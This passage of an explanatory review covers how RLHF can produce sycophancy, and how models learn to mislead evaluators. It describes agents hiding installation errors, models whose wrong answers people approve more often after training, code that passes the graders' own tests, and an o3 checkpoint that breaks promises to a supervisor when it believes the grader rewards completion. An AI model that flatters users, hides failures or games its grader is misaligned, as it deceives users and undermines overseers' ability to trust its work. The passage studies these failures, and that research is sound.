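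OpenAI's checks before launch had a similar weakness. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they mostly measure the same user approval that the new reward already measured. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

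### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy was still common in 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research finding that AI systems giving personal advice approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result, and that researchers typically rely on automated judges without checking them against people's perceptions.

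Researchers can look for the source of sycophancy by testing the same model at successive stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training follows. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage. They measured how often the models dropped correct answers when users objected, how often they sided with a user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often they flattered users or avoided challenging them when giving advice.

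| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
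| Flatters or avoids challenging | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

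Percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% doubles its odds of siding with the user, a larger shift than a reward gap of 0.5 produces at strength 1. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers also activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The elements of Shapira and colleagues' mechanism are therefore present, but in most of these cases something else outweighed them.

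The study doesn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had themselves gone through preference training. Those models could have passed on sycophancy that began with human evaluators. The preference data for the small models in the study may also differ from what large companies collect from paid workers.

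Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement over sycophancy's origin by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even base models moved toward it, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often.

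This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2. The base models in Yang and colleagues' study gave in much more often, but they faced a series of increasingly forceful objections, some with citations. Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument.

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much RLHF contributes to sycophancy. The newer evidence shows that RLHF is not the only source, at least in small open models, and suggests that its effect is inconsistent. Much of the sycophancy is already present in the starting model's rate of agreement, $p$ in the formula above. Preference training can raise or lower that rate, depending on which answers earn the most reward.

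### Remedies

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

In the worked example with equal rewards, the smallest penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap. The model would still endorse the false belief 30% of the time, as it did before RLHF, so the penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy from earlier stages. It also requires a detector for both agreement and false beliefs during training, and a strongly optimised policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N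 selection. Whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one remains untested.

Another proposal is to have someone other than the person who wrote the prompt label the answers. The writer is especially likely to share any misconception in the prompt, and so may prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate labellers would make models less sycophantic, but nobody has yet compared the two arrangements directly. Separate labellers wouldn't remove the whole problem, since Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers had not written the prompts and still sometimes chose the false answer. They may also favour a supportive answer out of kindness to the user.

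Shapira and colleagues also suggest replacing some human judgements with feedback based on explicit written rules, again without testing it. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who added a written request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. Best-of-N selection produced less sycophantic answers with this request than without it, but they did not use the modified reward model to train a model. Rules also help only if they affect the reward or the launch decision. OpenAI's written guidelines, for example, explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

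Yang and colleagues recommend changing the data used before preference training, because much of the sycophancy they measured had already appeared by then. In all three models, the four datasets that most strongly activated the pattern linked to sycophancy were for supervised fine-tuning, and the data that activated it strongly often involved personas and cheerful language. The researchers haven't yet retrained a model without those datasets, so it isn't known how much sycophancy this would remove.

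## Behaviour that evaluators misjudge and tasks they cannot judge

Evaluators with no bias toward agreement can still reward the wrong output when they cannot see its flaw, do not have time to find it, or cannot understand it.

### What evaluators cannot see

In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. The evaluators watched flat video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. Hovering and grasping looked the same on screen, so the evaluators' choices could not favour grasping, and the hand could mislead them without any intention to deceive. Casper and colleagues use this case to illustrate partial observability. OpenAI solved the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible.

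AI assistants now do much of their work out of the user's view, for example when they read web pages or run commands. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that the evaluator sees an observation $O(s)$ of what really happened, $s$, and forms a belief $B$ about what might have produced it. The evaluator then judges by the average reward under that belief. RLHF therefore learns

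$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true total reward and $s'$ runs over everything that could have happened.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't find out. Showing errors is then worth 2.5 on average and hiding them 2, so the agent should show them.

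An evaluator who sees no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software, and not trying is worth 0. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, they will value silence at −1.2 and hiding errors at 4.4 on average. RLHF will teach the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator puts that chance at five in six or higher.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy looks better because it makes evaluators overestimate it more. Suspicious evaluators create a different problem, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to prove that it did well. For example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and an evaluator who takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing will teach it to print long logs that nobody wants to read. The paper's main theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines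 what the evaluator sees. If the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look as good, then RLHF's preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, even with unlimited comparisons.

A developer who knew exactly what evaluators could see and what they believed could try to correct for their limited view. This correction found the best policy in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that the correction can fail even with unlimited data. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so evaluators' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with suppressed errors can therefore fit every choice perfectly, as long as it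 undervalues the other case enough to keep the average the same.

The fix for the robot hand supports Casper and colleagues' view that partial observability is a tractable problem. Lang and colleagues' result shows why it is important to let evaluators see more, since correcting the data afterwards may not work.

### Too little time to check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people with limited time to catch. For questions about long stories, their models chose between two options and wrote an argument for their choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. The models also wrote programs to solve coding problems. Ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

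After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the models were hardly more often correct. The researchers measured false approvals on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on answers to these questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
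| Reading | Model of people's comparisons of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases the researchers highlight, 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming, come from the first and last rows. Evaluators didn't put in less effort on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests but passed all of the evaluator's.

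Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the reading experiment. The software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 for the model in training. GPT-4o judged about 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened stories. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them. In their reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

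They then reran the version based on comparisons of chatbot answers. This time they gave the policy and the reward model full stories, used a newer language model, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluations.

Their results don't show that the missing text alone caused the original finding. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to be accurate, but either the new language model or the reasoning prompts had already removed the decline that they call reward hacking. This contradicts their summary, which says the missing information was entirely responsible.

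Wen and colleagues reply that many companies also cut long texts because they lack the computing power to train on them. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The point about time has some merit, but a hurried reader who has the story can still check a quotation, which the reward model could not do without the story. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence about partial observability than about lack of time.

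People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the re-examination does not dispute this. But the reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect.

The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main weakness is that the reward came from two tests chosen to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The imitation was fairly close. Passing the two tests correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts and only 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and passing the full set of tests. When Wen and colleagues used the full set as the reward instead, the programs became correct more often and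 misled people much less. This suggests that training on a reward with people's blind spots produces outputs that exploit those blind spots, at least for small models on coding problems.

### Policies that follow the grader

The policies above could have found the evaluators' weaknesses by trial and error. A policy could also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

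They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
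|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Comparing opposite beliefs separates two explanations for good behaviour. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column, but the late version broke it less often. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users as well as leadership. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

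This is evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to satisfy the grader rather than users or developers. The grader was an automated program for scoring code, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF, which relies on human comparisons, produces the same tendency. If it did, comparisons would be a poor way to detect it, because a policy that seeks approval and one that does what people want behave identically wherever evaluators reward the right behaviour.

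### Faults that extra time does not reveal

According to Casper and colleagues, a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues found that people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which people missed security weaknesses introduced by AI coding assistants.

RLHF relies on people being able to recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Evaluators could do this for a robot's backflip because success is visible at a glance. To judge a summary, they have to compare each claim with the source, notice what is missing and decide whether it matters, which may take as much understanding as writing the summary.

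Evaluators can miss half of the errors and still prefer the better output on average. Suppose one summary has a critical error, the other has none, and an evaluator notices the error 45% of the time. If they choose at random when they miss it, they pick the sound summary in 72.5% of comparisons, and more labels will make the right ranking clearer. But if the flawed summary reads better and they choose it whenever they miss the error, they pick it in 55% of comparisons, and collecting more labels will strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking.

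Training also changes which errors are left. Suppose a model makes 100 critical errors across a set of summaries and evaluators notice 45 of them. If training removes 40 of those 45 and none of the others, 60 remain, and evaluators notice only 5. The summaries contain 40% fewer errors, but evaluators see 89% fewer. They now miss 92% of the remaining errors, although their ability hasn't changed. Wen and colleagues saw a related pattern in their programming task, where the trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

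Collecting more human judgements of the trained model would not expose this problem, because the evaluators would have the same blind spots as those who supplied the training preferences. This is the argument for scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise systems on tasks they couldn't judge well unaided.

### Help from AI, and its limits

One such method is to have an AI system point out possible faults, since confirming that a particular sentence contradicts the source is much easier than searching a whole summary for errors. Saunders and colleagues tried this with written critiques, and McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). However, Wen and colleagues object that most studies of AI help, though not Saunders and colleagues', haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

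False alarms can cancel much of the benefit of an assistant. Suppose the evaluator who picks the sound summary 72.5% of the time gets an assistant that flags 80% of flawed summaries. If the assistant never flags a sound summary, and the evaluator chooses at random when neither summary has a flag, the evaluator picks correctly 90% of the time. If the assistant also flags 30% of sound summaries and the evaluator believes every flag, this falls to 75%, barely better than with no help. The assistant is therefore most useful when the evaluator can check what it reports.

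AI judges that replace the evaluator don't have that safeguard. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether newer models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred, a task that is hard even for specialists. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the models scored close to chance, with margins of error of about ±10 points. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

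Some of Fable 5's errors seem to have been systematic. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on these 18 pairs, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

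The human figure of 77% applies to relatively clear cases. The team selected pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after discussion, was highly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. The ten researchers who provided the judgements had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including time to discuss it with a colleague. Before those discussions, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. On most pairs of proposals, the researchers might therefore have done little better than the AI models.

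*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which studied research proposals more generally, found a similar gap. It measured how closely each judge's ranking of proposals matched the average ranking of a human panel, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual reviewers scored 0.57, and the best AI judge, the now-dated GPT-4.1, scored 0.42. Both studies' results count against replacing human evaluators with AI, but neither study tested whether people judge better with AI help.

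### Whether these limits are fundamental

Casper and colleagues classify difficult tasks and misleading outputs as fundamental problems, meaning that RLHF cannot solve them. But their definition of RLHF allows evaluators to have help. If an evaluator reads an AI critique, checks it and then chooses, the result is still a human comparison. The limits are therefore fundamental for unaided evaluators, but whether they are fundamental for assisted ones depends on how good the assistance can become.

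One objection to giving evaluators AI help is that it creates a bootstrapping problem, because someone has to make sure that the assistant is trustworthy too. This objection is strong where a critique is as hard to judge as the original work, but weaker where the evaluator can check the critique independently, for example by running a program on the input that is supposed to break it. If an evaluator simply accepts the assistant's verdict, it is borderline whether the label still counts as human feedback. A person formally provides it, but the judgement comes from the AI system, and the reward model will learn the assistant's mistakes.

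Rewards that a program can check avoid some of these difficulties, since fatigue and a confident tone don't affect test results. But people still decide what to check. Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write programs that passed them but failed on other inputs. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. When the researchers rewarded answers to reading questions only for being correct, the policy's arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure.

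Many important questions have no such check. Baig and colleagues give the example of research that depends on forecasting the risks of future AI systems, where nobody can yet look up the right answer. They used human judgement as the standard for their test because they had nothing better, and kept the cases where people were most likely to agree. Any disagreement between a model and the researchers' labels counts as an error, even if the model is right.
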